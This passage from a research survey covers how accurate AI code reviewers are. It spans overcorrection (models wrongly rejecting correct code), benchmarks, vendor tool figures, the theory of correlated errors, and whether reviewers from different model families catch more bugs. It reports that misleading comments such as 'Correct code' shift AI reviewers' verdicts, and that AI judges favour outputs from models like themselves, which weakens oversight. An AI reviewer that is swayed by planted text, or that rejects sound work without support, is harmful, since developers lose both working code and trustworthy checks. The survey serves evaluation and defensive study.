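| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with explanation and fix | 62.3% | 5.4% |

Jin and Chen use the term "overcorrection" for a model's tendency to reject correct code. Asking for an explanation and a fix increased overcorrection for all five models on all three benchmarks. Asking only for an explanation had a less consistent effect, as Claude's results show.

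GPT-4o caught a few more faulty functions under the longer requests, but its overall accuracy fell from 80% to 63% when it had to explain its answers, and to 56% when it also had to offer a fix. Guessing would give 50%, because half the functions were faulty.

Being asked for an explanation, rather than writing one, probably shifted the models' verdicts, because they gave the verdict first. This applies at least to a model like GPT-4o, which writes its answer without a separate reasoning stage. The longest prompt asked for an explanation and a fix only if the answer was no, which may have made no seem like the expected answer.

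The reviewers' explanations were often unsupported. Jin and Chen categorized 4,190 explanations that AI reviewers gave for rejecting correct code. In nearly half, the reviewer claimed a logic error, often without naming an input on which the function would fail. In another 14%, the reviewer relied on a requirement that wasn't in the description. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

To reduce false rejections, Jin and Chen ran the proposed fix and compared it with the original code. If both passed the same tests and gave the same outputs, their system overturned the rejection. This cut the average false rejection rate on MBPP from 69% to 29%, while false acceptances rose slightly. However, the system used the benchmark's own tests, which are designed to distinguish correct code from faulty code. A reviewer of new code has no such tests, so the benefit would probably be smaller in practice.

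An older comparison found the opposite fault. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) had eight models judge 2,686 Java and Python functions and compared their verdicts with test results. GPT-4-turbo, the best of the eight, accepted half of the Java functions that failed their tests. In Python, it accepted 35% of the failing functions and only 46% of the passing ones. Its agreement with the tests, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python.

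All eight models are long out of date, and they were given only the description and the function, without the surrounding project. Crupi and colleagues also had to check the tests and discard 26 Java problems because a function that did nothing useful would have passed.

Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, to accept or reject finished changes to real projects without knowing who had written them. The models were right 53% of the time. These changes were much harder to judge than short exercises, and the faulty ones probably included many that had already passed the tests their author wrote, which are the cases where a reviewer is most needed.

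### Comments that change the verdict

An AI reviewer's verdict can also depend on text that doesn't affect what the code does. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) took 200 correct and 200 incorrect solutions to beginners' programming problems in each of five languages. They removed the comments and then added misleading cues, such as a comment reading "Correct code", a claim that an expert had written the program, or a function that the program never called.

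On Python, GPT-4o originally accepted 84.7% of the correct programs and rejected 63.1% of the incorrect ones. With "Correct code" at the top, it accepted 92.2% of the correct programs but rejected only 51.0% of the incorrect ones. With comments describing the wrong task, it accepted only 60.5% of the correct programs but rejected 82.5% of the incorrect ones.

The reviewer's accuracy over both groups barely changed, from 73.9% originally to between 71% and 72% with either kind of comment. The comments mainly made it more lenient or more severe with all code, good and bad. This is still a serious weakness, because whoever writes the comments can influence whether the reviewer wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects code. Asking the models to write test cases before giving a verdict did not remove the effect.

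The models in that study, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are all old, but Yang and colleagues saw something similar with much newer ones. In a change to Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, a comment and the pull request's description stated what a condition was supposed to do. The code did something else, but every model endorsed it. A coding agent usually writes the code, comments and description, so one misunderstanding can appear in all three.

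### What the error rates mean for a team

Jin and Chen, like Moon and colleagues, used equal numbers of correct and faulty programs. In most projects only a minority of changes are faulty, so a reviewer's warnings are less reliable than its scores in these studies suggest.

Suppose a team receives 1,000 changes, of which 100 are defective. Its reviewer flags 60% of the defective changes and 20% of the sound ones. That gives 60 correct flags and 180 false ones, so only a quarter of the 240 flags are correct. The reviewer approves the other 760 changes, 40 of which are defective.

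Approval lowers the risk that a change is defective from 10% to about 5%. But three out of four flags are wrong. If half of all changes were defective, instead of 10%, only one in four of the same reviewer's flags would be wrong.

The next table repeats the calculation for 1,000 changes, 100 of them defective, using two of the measured sets of error rates. Those rates were measured on single functions, so the results only illustrate the range.

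| Reviewer | Flags that are right | Approvals that are defective |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | 60 of 240 | 40 of 760 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 on MBPP, verdict only | 93 of 620 | 7 of 380 |
| GPT-4-turbo on Java functions | 50 of 302 | 50 of 698 |

Claude's approvals would be the most trustworthy, but it would reject 527 correct changes along with 93 defective ones, which few teams would tolerate. If a coding agent needed Claude's approval to merge, it would also make hundreds of unnecessary revisions, each of which could break working code.

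### Benchmarks built on real pull requests

Early evaluations often used planted bugs. OpenAI tested CriticGPT (2024), a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code, partly on bugs that people had inserted. The 2026 benchmarks use bugs that developers introduced by accident.

In Yang and colleagues' set, human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the change was merged. The other half were found after the merge, and the researchers traced each one to the pull request that introduced it. A panel of three models checked whether any of the agent's findings matched the known bug, and its results agreed closely with human labels on a sample. The table shows how often a match appeared among the first five findings.

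| Model | Bugs caught before merging | Bugs discovered after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 54.7% | 33.4% |

Averaged over both groups, the best result rose from 47.7% with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, to 71.9% with Claude Opus 5 in July. The right-hand column better shows what an AI reviewer adds, because those bugs had got past whatever review the project already had.

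The study measured recall but not precision. Claude Opus 5 listed about six findings per review, and roughly one in eight matched the known bug. Some of the others were surely real problems that nobody had recorded, but we cannot tell how many.

In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) report a much lower headline figure, with the best systems finding about a third of known defects. They had AI reviewers examine the pull requests that introduced 174 bugs from SWE-bench Verified. The strongest models they tested were GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini, which probably explains much of the difference. All the bugs were still in the code after the merge, and GPT-5 mini found 33.7% of them, almost exactly its score on the same kind of bug in Yang and colleagues' study.

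Pereira and colleagues also tested Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google. Automated judges rated 78.0% of its comments useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known defects. A team that judged the tool by the quality of its comments would have greatly overestimated how well it protected them. The usefulness ratings are also uncertain, because three expert developers who labelled 60 of another system's comments often disagreed with each other.

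Other benchmarks treat human review comments as the correct answers. In *SWE-PRBench* (2026), none of the eight models, some of them old, found more than 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. *Adversarial Review* (2026) tested adding a second AI reviewer on the same benchmark, and F1 rose only from 0.495 to 0.503.

Models may also do better on public code because their training data could have included the later fixes. Yang and colleagues therefore built 800 more tasks from two large private codebases at one company, and detection fell by up to 25.5 points. The models' unfamiliarity with the code may explain part of the drop, but about a fifth of it arose because fewer of the private bugs were visible in the changed lines (22.8%, compared with 46.1% of the public ones).

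Bugs visible in the changed lines were generally much easier to catch than other bugs, and large changes were harder to review than small ones. Both findings matter for agents' work because agents can produce very large changes quickly and a mistake may depend on code elsewhere in the project.

### Figures from tools in use

Deployed tools leave a public record of which comments developers act on. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 500,000 reviewed pull requests from GitHub and used a language model to match each tool's suggestions with the developer's later changes. In this study, precision is the share of a tool's suggestions that developers acted on. Recall is the share that the tool had pointed out, among all the issues developers fixed after the review.

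| Tool | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic | 75.5% | 46.6% | 57.6% |
| Qodo | about 60% | 47.2% | 53.0% |
| CodeRabbit | about 55% | 49.9% | 52.3% |
| Claude | about 60% | 46.0% | 51.9% |

(The rounded precision figures are calculated from recall and F1.)

This recall leaves out bugs that neither the tool nor the developer noticed, so it doesn't measure the share of all real defects that the tool finds. The tool also affects which defects are counted, because developers are more likely to fix a problem it mentions. Precision is unreliable for a different reason: developers may act on a needless suggestion or ignore a good one. Experts who checked 150 comments without seeing how the developer had responded judged 60.7% to be about real issues.

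Zhang and colleagues also excluded from their sample more than half of the merged pull requests that an AI tool had reviewed, because nobody commented or changed the code after the review. Some of those reviews may have contained nothing useful, and others may not have been read. Among the remaining pull requests, F1 was nearly 28 points lower for changes of 1,000 lines or more than for changes of up to 50 lines, almost entirely because recall was lower.

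Figures like these are partly self-reported. One of the paper's authors works for Greptile and another for Augment, and the comparison includes both companies' reviewers. Greptile's came second for precision. The paper discloses these affiliations and notes that every vendor that publishes a benchmark wins it.

*OpenCodeReview* (2026) fits that pattern, since its developers' own tool had the highest F1 with every model they tried. Even by their own figures, the tool's precision was only 25–38% and its recall 12–20%. Claude Code reached a recall of 23–29% with two of the models, but only 7–8% of its comments matched a listed issue. Codex made few comments and found about 5% of the issues. The same products look far better in Zhang and colleagues' data, where the developer's response determines what counts as correct.

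The effect on people's work is less clear than you would expect from the scores. Yang and colleagues cite *Automated Code Review in Practice* (2025), an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests. Developers acted on many of the automated comments but complained that others were faulty or irrelevant, and pull requests took longer to close on average.

### CodeRabbit's count of issues in AI-written code

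CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, has also used its tool to compare AI-written with human-written code. It reported about 1.7 times as many issues in pull requests written with AI. This figure compares the issues the tool flagged, so it reflects the tool's errors as well as actual defects.

Suppose the tool raises 10 issues in a group of human-written changes and 17 in a similar group of AI-written ones, and 6 issues in each group are real. The ratio of issues raised is 1.7, although the tool found the same number of real defects in both groups. It might make more false alarms on AI-written code because that code is longer or more repetitive. The true ratio could also be higher than 1.7, because a tool that overlooks the same kinds of defects as the models that wrote the code will miss more of the defects in AI-written changes.

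Reviewing more code with the same tool wouldn't settle this, because the same errors would recur. People would have to check a sample of the tool's findings in both groups and look for defects it missed in each, without knowing who wrote the code. CodeRabbit also has a commercial interest in the result, since companies that believe AI-written code has more faults have more reason to buy a review tool.

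### Maintainability

Most of these benchmarks leave out the problems that tests can't detect. Yang and colleagues removed comments about style, naming and restructuring, and Pereira and colleagues focused on verifiable defects, which they considered less subjective. An AI reviewer could therefore score well on either benchmark and still approve badly structured code.

The most favourable evidence comes from *ProjDevBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build whole projects. A language model and several human annotators scored the same submissions for qualities such as readability and organisation, and their scores correlated strongly. The model also agreed fairly well with the annotators on whether a submission broke an explicit rule, with a kappa of 0.71. But the annotators were not maintainers responsible for the code. The strong correlation also shows only that the model and the annotators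 ranked the submissions in a similar order, and they could still disagree about which ones to reject.

A reviewer that can score readability when asked may still not mention it unprompted. Yang and colleagues compared the bugs that agents caught with those that human reviewers had caught before merging. After accounting for other differences, people's odds of catching a bug that affected maintainability were 2.7 times the agents', although people were worse at catching severe bugs. The comparison covers only problems that somebody had treated as bugs, so it mostly leaves out duplicated helper functions and awkward designs. The standard prompt also emphasized important findings, which may have discouraged the agents from mentioning maintainability.

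The maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of human patches that their own projects had already merged, so an AI reviewer shouldn't be expected to agree with maintainers perfectly. A fair test would have several maintainers and an AI reviewer review the same patches that pass the tests, then check whether the AI reviewer disagreed with the maintainers more than they disagreed with each other.

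## Why two checkers can miss the same errors

A second reviewer helps only by finding defects that the first one missed, so its value depends on whether the two tend to miss the same ones. The best-known experiment on shared mistakes, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), studied programs instead of reviewers. Knight and Leveson had 27 students write the same program separately and counted how often several versions failed on the same input.

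### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The experiment tested the assumption behind N-version programming, a technique for safety-critical systems. Several teams write the same program, the system runs all the versions, and the majority output wins. The technique assumes that the versions fail independently, in which case a majority will almost never be wrong at once. It has always been expensive, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people have started experimenting with multiple versions now that language models can write them cheaply.

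Nine of the students were at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. They worked from one specification, for a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version first had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a single set could have filtered the same faults out of all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted 28th version.

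Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to only about 127 joint failures, a tenth of the actual number. Chance can't plausibly explain the difference. The test statistic was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at 99% confidence.

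Some of the shared faults were ordinary human oversights. The program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which can be done by measuring the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case, which occurs when the chosen point lies between the other two. As a result, one version failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson attributed the fault to a weak grasp of geometry, not to the specification. In their preliminary analysis, every common fault involved versions from both universities.

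### The dispute over the experiment

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three of his former students. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson quote the critics' objections and answer each one.

One objection was that the students had worked too casually, on too small a problem and with too little testing, so the result measured a poor process rather than the technique. Another was that a more careful UCLA study had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults in its six versions before acceptance.

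Knight and Leveson replied that their versions had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates, though they conceded that one of those experiments may have used unusually hard test cases. They also pointed out that the newer UCLA study had not tested for independence. Counting identical faults cannot replace that test, because many of the joint failures in Knight and Leveson's own experiment came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the programs. A NASA-led group that included John Kelly, one of the critics, had also rejected independence after analysing 20 other programs written by a method close to UCLA's.

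The NASA result is the strongest part of the reply because it addresses the complaint about method with data. The complaint about scale is harder to dismiss, because the programs had only 327 to 1,004 lines and Knight and Leveson limited their own conclusion to the one problem they had studied.

Their figures show a large benefit from extra versions, which they never claimed were useless. An average version failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while a majority vote among three versions failed on about 40, making failures roughly 17 times rarer. Under the usual assumption that versions fail independently, the vote would have failed on only about one input in a million, an improvement of more than 600 times.

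### Why separate work does not make errors independent

A year before the experiment appeared in a journal, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed mathematically that separately written versions of a program should be expected to fail together because some inputs are harder to handle than others. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) extended the argument from writing programs to finding faults in them, so it applies directly to reviewers.

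Let θ be the probability that a checker misses a particular defect. It is low for an obvious defect and high for a subtle one, and its average over all defects is p, the checker's overall miss rate. Two checkers of the same kind, working separately, both miss a given defect with probability θ × θ. Averaged over all defects, this gives

P(both miss) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

Here E is the average and Var is the variance, the average squared distance from p. If the checkers' errors were independent over the whole set of defects, the joint miss rate would be p². Variance can't be negative, so the true rate is at least p², and it equals p² only if every defect is equally hard to find.

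Take a checker that misses half the defects with probability 0.7 and the other half with probability 0.1. Its overall miss rate is 0.4, so independence predicts that two such checkers will both miss 0.4² = 0.16 of the defects. The actual figure is

(0.7² + 0.1²) / 2 = 0.25

Although the two checkers have not influenced each other, a miss by the first is evidence that the defect is hard. Seven in eight of the defects the first checker misses come from the hard half, and the second checker is likely to miss those too. It therefore misses 62.5% of the defects the first one missed, compared with 40% of all defects.

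More checkers of the same kind help less and less:

| Number of similar checkers | All miss, if errors were independent | All miss, in this example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 25% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 17.2% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 8.4% |

After a few rounds, nearly all the remaining defects are hard ones, and each new checker finds only about 30% of them. Eckhardt and Lee gave a similar example for programs that vote. In their hypothetical population, an average program failed on two inputs in 10,000. If the programs failed independently, five versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but because some inputs were harder than others, it took seventeen.

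### Checkers with different weaknesses

The calculation changes if the second checker finds different things difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that teams develop by different methods. For two checkers A and B, the corresponding formula is

P(both miss) = E[θ_A × θ_B] = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

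The last term is the covariance. It is positive if the defects that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B.

If A is the checker from the example and B has the opposite weaknesses, B misses A's hard defects with probability 0.1 and A's easy ones with probability 0.7. Each misses 40% of the defects on its own. Together they miss 7% (0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07), which is less than half of what independence predicts and slightly more than a quarter of what two copies of A would miss.

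Even if B has different weaknesses from A, pairing them can be worse than running A twice if B is too weak overall. If B missed A's hard defects with probability 0.6 and the easy ones with probability 0.9, the pair would miss 25.5% of defects, slightly more than two copies of A, even though the covariance is negative. A team with one strong reviewer may therefore gain more from running it twice than from adding a much worse one.

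There is a limit to how badly a mixed pair can do, however. Since (θ_A − θ_B)² can't be negative, neither can its average, and multiplying out the square gives

E[θ_A × θ_B] ≤ (E[θ_A²] + E[θ_B²]) / 2

A mixed pair never misses more errors than the average of what a pair of As would miss and what a pair of Bs would miss. If two As are as good as two Bs, using one of each does at least as well as either pair.

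Littlewood and colleagues illustrated the model with data on two simulated railway-signalling programs. Each had eight faults of kinds found in real signalling work. Twenty-seven students looked for the faults by checking the code, and 36 others by testing what the program did. The two groups found quite different faults difficult to find. In the second program, 15% of the checkers and 94% of the testers missed one particular fault, while 81% of the checkers and 28% of the testers missed another.

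| Checks applied | Faults missed, program 1 | Faults missed, program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One code check | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| One round of testing | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| Two code checks | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two rounds of testing | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if errors were independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

Pairing one check of each kind worked best for both programs. In the first program the covariance was slightly positive, so the mixed pair did a little worse than independence would predict, but it still beat two code checks. The exact percentages mean little, because Littlewood and colleagues calculated the figures for pairs from the individual miss rates and each program had only eight faults. The result still supports using tests and review together, because the two methods can miss different faults even when each misses nearly half of them.

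### What overlap does not prove

In the example with a joint miss rate of 0.25, the two checkers may have nothing in common except that both find the same defects hard. Two AI reviewers may miss the same bug because they share training data, or because almost anybody would miss it, for instance when it depends on a file that the change doesn't touch. A large overlap is therefore a sign of correlated errors, but it doesn't show what causes them.

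Researchers can separate the two explanations by giving several pairs of reviewers the same defects. If each defect were equally hard for every model, two reviewers from one family would miss the same defects no more often than two equally good reviewers from different families. Any extra overlap within a family would point to something its members share.

This comparison can't detect a weakness that all the model families share. To find one, researchers need a different kind of checker, such as people or tests, that easily catches what the models miss. In Yang and colleagues' comparison of agents with human reviewers, people were relatively better at catching bugs that affected maintainability, which may be a sign of such a weakness.

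### How similar are the errors of language models?

Researchers have measured shared errors in language models mostly with multiple-choice questions. Two accurate models will agree on most answers simply because both are usually right, so the raw rate of agreement is a poor measure of similarity. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure called CAPA that corrects for this:

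CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

The observed agreement, c_obs, is the probability that the two models give the same answer, averaged over the questions. The expected agreement, c_exp, is what two unrelated models with the same accuracies would reach by chance. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂ and every question has n options,

c_exp = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) / (n − 1)

The first part covers questions that both get right, and the second covers questions where both happen to pick the same wrong option. As with Cohen's kappa, 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

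For example, two models each get 70 right on the same 100 four-option questions. Their expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52. Both are right on 60 questions and both are wrong on 20, and they choose the same wrong answer on 16 of those 20. They therefore agree on 76 questions, so CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52) / 0.48 = 0.5. The full version replaces each answer with the probabilities the model gives to the options. Two models that split 51 to 49 between the same two options, in opposite directions, then count as nearly alike even though their top answers differ.

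Goel and colleagues used CAPA to study nine AI judges, which marked written answers from 39 models as correct or incorrect without seeing a reference answer. Each judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct, compared with 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. But Llama-3.1-70B did better on the multiple-choice version of the test, where it got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%.

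More accurate models also tend to be more similar to a good judge, which could by itself explain why judges gave similar models higher scores. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was weaker but still present for all nine judges, at between 0.35 and 0.65. They don't claim to have shown that similarity causes the higher scores, but a judge is likely to miss a mistake it would have made itself, which would explain at least part of the correlation. An AI reviewer could likewise miss an error in code that rests on a misunderstanding it shares.

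In a separate analysis of 130 models, Goel and colleagues compared each one with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More capable models made more similar errors. If this trend holds for code review, better reviewers will miss fewer defects, but a second reviewer will catch fewer of the defects the first one missed than its own score suggests.

CAPA's expected agreement treats all questions as equally hard, which is the weakness Eckhardt and Lee identified. Two unrelated models with the miss rates from the earlier example, 0.7 on half the questions and 0.1 on the rest, would score about 0.20 instead of 0. Goel and colleagues checked whether difficulty explained the trend with capability and found only slightly more similarity on harder questions. That makes the trend more credible, but it doesn't show how much of the similarity at a given level of capability comes from the questions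 themselves.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used a simpler measure in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Across more than 350 models, they looked at how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, 71 models had answered questions with three wrong options each. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, and usually nine wrong options, they matched 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% at random.

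Random picking gives a very low baseline for agreement between models, because the wrong options in a test are rarely equally tempting. If one of three wrong options attracted three quarters of the errors, two unrelated models that both answered wrongly would choose the same option 59% of the time. A mistake in the answer key would also raise the apparent agreement, since two models that both gave the true answer would be counted as sharing an error.

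With accuracy taken into account, two models from the same company matched about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs on the Hugging Face leaderboard, but only 2 points more often on HELM. Accuracy mattered more on HELM, where a model one standard deviation more accurate than average matched others about 5 points more often. On this evidence, choosing a model from another company removes only a small part of the similarity.

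Models from different companies can also give the same wrong answers. One model from Google and one from Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found similar results in forecasting. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini predicted the outcomes of 568 questions, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. The study gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on different questions. Some correlation is also unavoidable in forecasting, because an event that surprises everybody pushes all the errors in the same direction.

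### From multiple choice to code review

These results may not carry over to code review. On a test question, a model that errs must choose one of a few wrong answers. A reviewer can write any comment or none, so a missed bug usually leaves no wrong answer to compare. Two reviewers may also fail to report the same bug for different reasons. One may never open the relevant file, while the other finds the problem but leaves it out as too minor. Prompts and tools affect both what a reviewer reads and what it reports, so the same model can miss different bugs in two products.

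Kim and colleagues' figure shows only how often two models' answers match when both are wrong. A team adding a second reviewer would also need to know how often both are wrong. Two pairs of models could have the same match rate of 60% even if one pair fails together on 5% of the questions and the other on 30%. The first pair would be far more useful to the team.

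## Does a reviewer from another model family find more?

Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line coding agent, can have another company's model review its work. GPT-5.5 reviews the work of Claude models, and a Claude model reviews the work of GPT models (GitHub, 2026). In an earlier test on SWE-bench Pro, GitHub found that adding GPT-5.4 as a reviewer for Claude Sonnet 4.6 closed 74.7% of the performance gap between Sonnet working alone and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6.

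That test can't show whether the reviewer's family mattered, because the comparison was with Sonnet working without a reviewer. A review by another Claude model might have helped as much. GPT-5.4 may also be better at programming than Sonnet, in which case Opus might have been just as good a reviewer.

A reviewer from another company usually differs from the model that wrote the code in three ways. It belongs to another model family, it may be stronger or weaker, and it starts in a fresh session, without the conversation in which the code was written. A team can make the last two changes within the same family. If Sonnet wrote the code, for example, Opus or a new Sonnet session can review it. Switching to another family adds a benefit only if the new reviewer finds more than these would.

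### Who reviews whom on GitHub

Most AI reviews of AI-written code come from the product that wrote it. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, searched a public dataset called CodAGE for the signatures that coding agents leave in their text and account names. They found 248,641 pull requests in which an AI product had reviewed an agent's work. The same product reviewed the work in 208,145 of them and a different product did in 45,269, with 4,773 counted in both groups because they had both kinds of review. Copilot reviewed Copilot's work in 166,442 pull requests.

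Four products had reviewed enough of both kinds to compare. The table shows their average number of comments per pull request.

| Reviewer | On its own product's work | On other products' work |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q | 8.08 | 4.94 |
| Copilot | 2.35 | 1.49 |
| Devin | 1.80 | 1.09 |
| OpenAI Codex | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Three of the four reviewers left more comments on average on their own product's code, but this does not show that they are stricter with it. Nobody checked whether the comments were right, and a reviewer may comment more because it finds more defects, raises more false alarms or is given larger changes. Most pull requests in the two groups received similar numbers of comments, and a minority with very many comments produced the difference in the averages. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb did not match the two groups by size, language or project, and they warn against interpreting the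 difference as causal.

A single product can also include models from different families. With GitHub's second-opinion feature, a GPT model can review code written by a Claude model within Copilot. The data show how common same-product review is, but not whether a reviewer from another family would find more.

### Another family or a stronger reviewer

Two models from different families are enough to separate the effect of family from that of reviewing skill, provided that each model writes code and reviews both sets. If one model is the better reviewer, it will do better on both sets. If reviewers also do better on code from another family, the stronger reviewer's lead will be larger on the other model's code than on its own.

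Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this design with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*. Each model wrote a program for each of 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems with hidden tests. Each model then reviewed its own programs and the other's. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but could not run any code, and it had to return either the draft or a corrected version.

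| Writer | Reviewer | Passed before review | Faulty programs fixed | Working programs broken | Passed after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 83 (71.6%) | 26 | 5 | 104 (89.7%) |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 (71.6%) | 21 | 6 | 98 (84.5%) |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 106 (91.4%) | 3 | 13 | 96 (82.8%) |
| Claude | Claude | 106 (91.4%) | 3 | 3 | 106 (91.4%) |

Both reviewers clearly improved GPT-5.5's programs. GPT-5.5's reviews made Claude's programs worse, and this effect is still statistically significant, though barely, after correcting for the number of comparisons. Claude's review of its own work made no net difference.

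Claude was the better reviewer of both sets, which looks like a difference in strength. It led GPT-5.5 by six programs on GPT-5.5's code and by ten on Claude's own code, whereas a benefit from cross-family review would have made the lead larger on GPT-5.5's code. The combined results also show no such benefit, with 200 of the 232 programs passing after cross-family review and 204 after same-model review. Each model writes once and reviews once in both totals, so differences in strength largely cancel out.

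Cross-family reviewers fixed 29 of the 43 faulty programs and broke 18 of the 189 working ones, while same-model reviewers fixed 24 and broke 9. A reviewer from another family may repair more and break more, but these counts are small enough for chance to explain the differences.

In some of the cases they read, Xiang and colleagues noticed that GPT-5.5, when unsure, tended to throw away a working structure and start again. In one problem it replaced a working sorted list with a different data structure that failed the hidden tests. They did not count how often this happened. Their prompt may have encouraged it, since the reviewer always had to return a program and never decided separately whether the draft needed changing. A reviewer that only writes comments would not directly cause such failures, because it doesn't change the code.

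One of Claude's fixes only removed formatting marks that had stopped the grader from reading the code, rather than correcting a bug in it. If many of GPT-5.5's drafts had this problem, its 71.6% score understates how well it programs, and part of the gain from review comes from fixing formatting.

Letting the stronger model write the code was the cheapest way to get good results. Claude alone passed 91.4% at $0.23 per task, while GPT-5.5 with Claude as its reviewer passed 89.7% at $0.44.

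### The same two models on real pull requests

Caridad (2026) tested the same models on real pull requests in *Models are worse at reviewing their own code* and did find the pattern that a family effect would produce. He collected 500 pull requests written with Claude Code and 500 written with Codex. He then used developers' reactions and the projects' later history to list about 1,500 comments that had pointed out genuine bugs. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 reviewed every pull request three times, and a language model matched their comments with the list.

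GPT-5.5 found a larger share of the serious bugs in Claude's code than Claude did, and Claude found a larger share of those in Codex's code than GPT-5.5 did. A difference in the reviewers' overall strength can't explain this by itself, because the stronger reviewer would have found more in both sets. All four recall figures fell between 50.5% and 62.0%, so the differences were modest, and Caridad gives no margins of error.

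The result also depended on the prompt. At first, GPT-5.5 posted one or two comments per review, while Claude posted seven or eight, and GPT-5.5's recall was very low. It often mentioned a bug in its reasoning but left it out of the review. Its recall recovered when Caridad told it to aim for seven to ten comments. Pushing it for slightly fewer comments might have put it behind Claude on both sets, and pushing for slightly more might have put it ahead on both. A family effect would still appear as a larger GPT-5.5 lead, or a smaller deficit, on Claude's code than on GPT-5.5's. Caridad measured only recall, so the test doesn't show how many false alarms the extra comments brought.

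Caridad's explanation is that a model tends to miss the types of bug it tends to introduce. For example, missing behaviour made up 35.1% of the bugs in Claude's pull requests and 24.2% in Codex's, and GPT-5.5 caught 69.0% of such bugs while Claude caught 63.3%. Weighting each model's recall on the eight types of bug by how common they are in each set gives GPT-5.5 a lead of about 0.5 points on Claude's code and Claude a lead of about 0.6 points on Codex's. The actual leads were at least 2 points, so the mix of bug types explains only a small part of the effect. If the rest is real, it must come from differences between bugs of the same type.

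Greptile, Caridad's employer, has a commercial interest in the result because it sells an AI reviewer that can use models from both companies. It turned the finding into a feature called Model Inversion, which sends code written by Claude to GPT for review, and vice versa. The list of genuine bugs may also be biased. If many of the comments on it came from Greptile's own reviewer, the list would favour whichever model family that reviewer was using at the time.

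The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. Greptile counted bugs found, and the contest study also slightly favors a reviewer from another model family if only fixes are counted. Claude fixed five more of GPT-5.5's faulty programs than GPT-5.5 did, and the two tied on Claude's. Counting breakages reversed the contest study's overall result, and Greptile's test had no equivalent measure.

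### Two reviews from one model or one from each family

A team that wants two AI reviews can run one model twice or two models once each. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared these options on 30 texts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in Korean, with ten each of Python code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Claude then planted five errors in each text, 150 in all. Claude, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models reviewed the texts under ten conditions with three runs each, or 900 sessions in total, and a program matched their findings with the planted errors.

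| Two reviews, each in a fresh session | Errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude twice | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |

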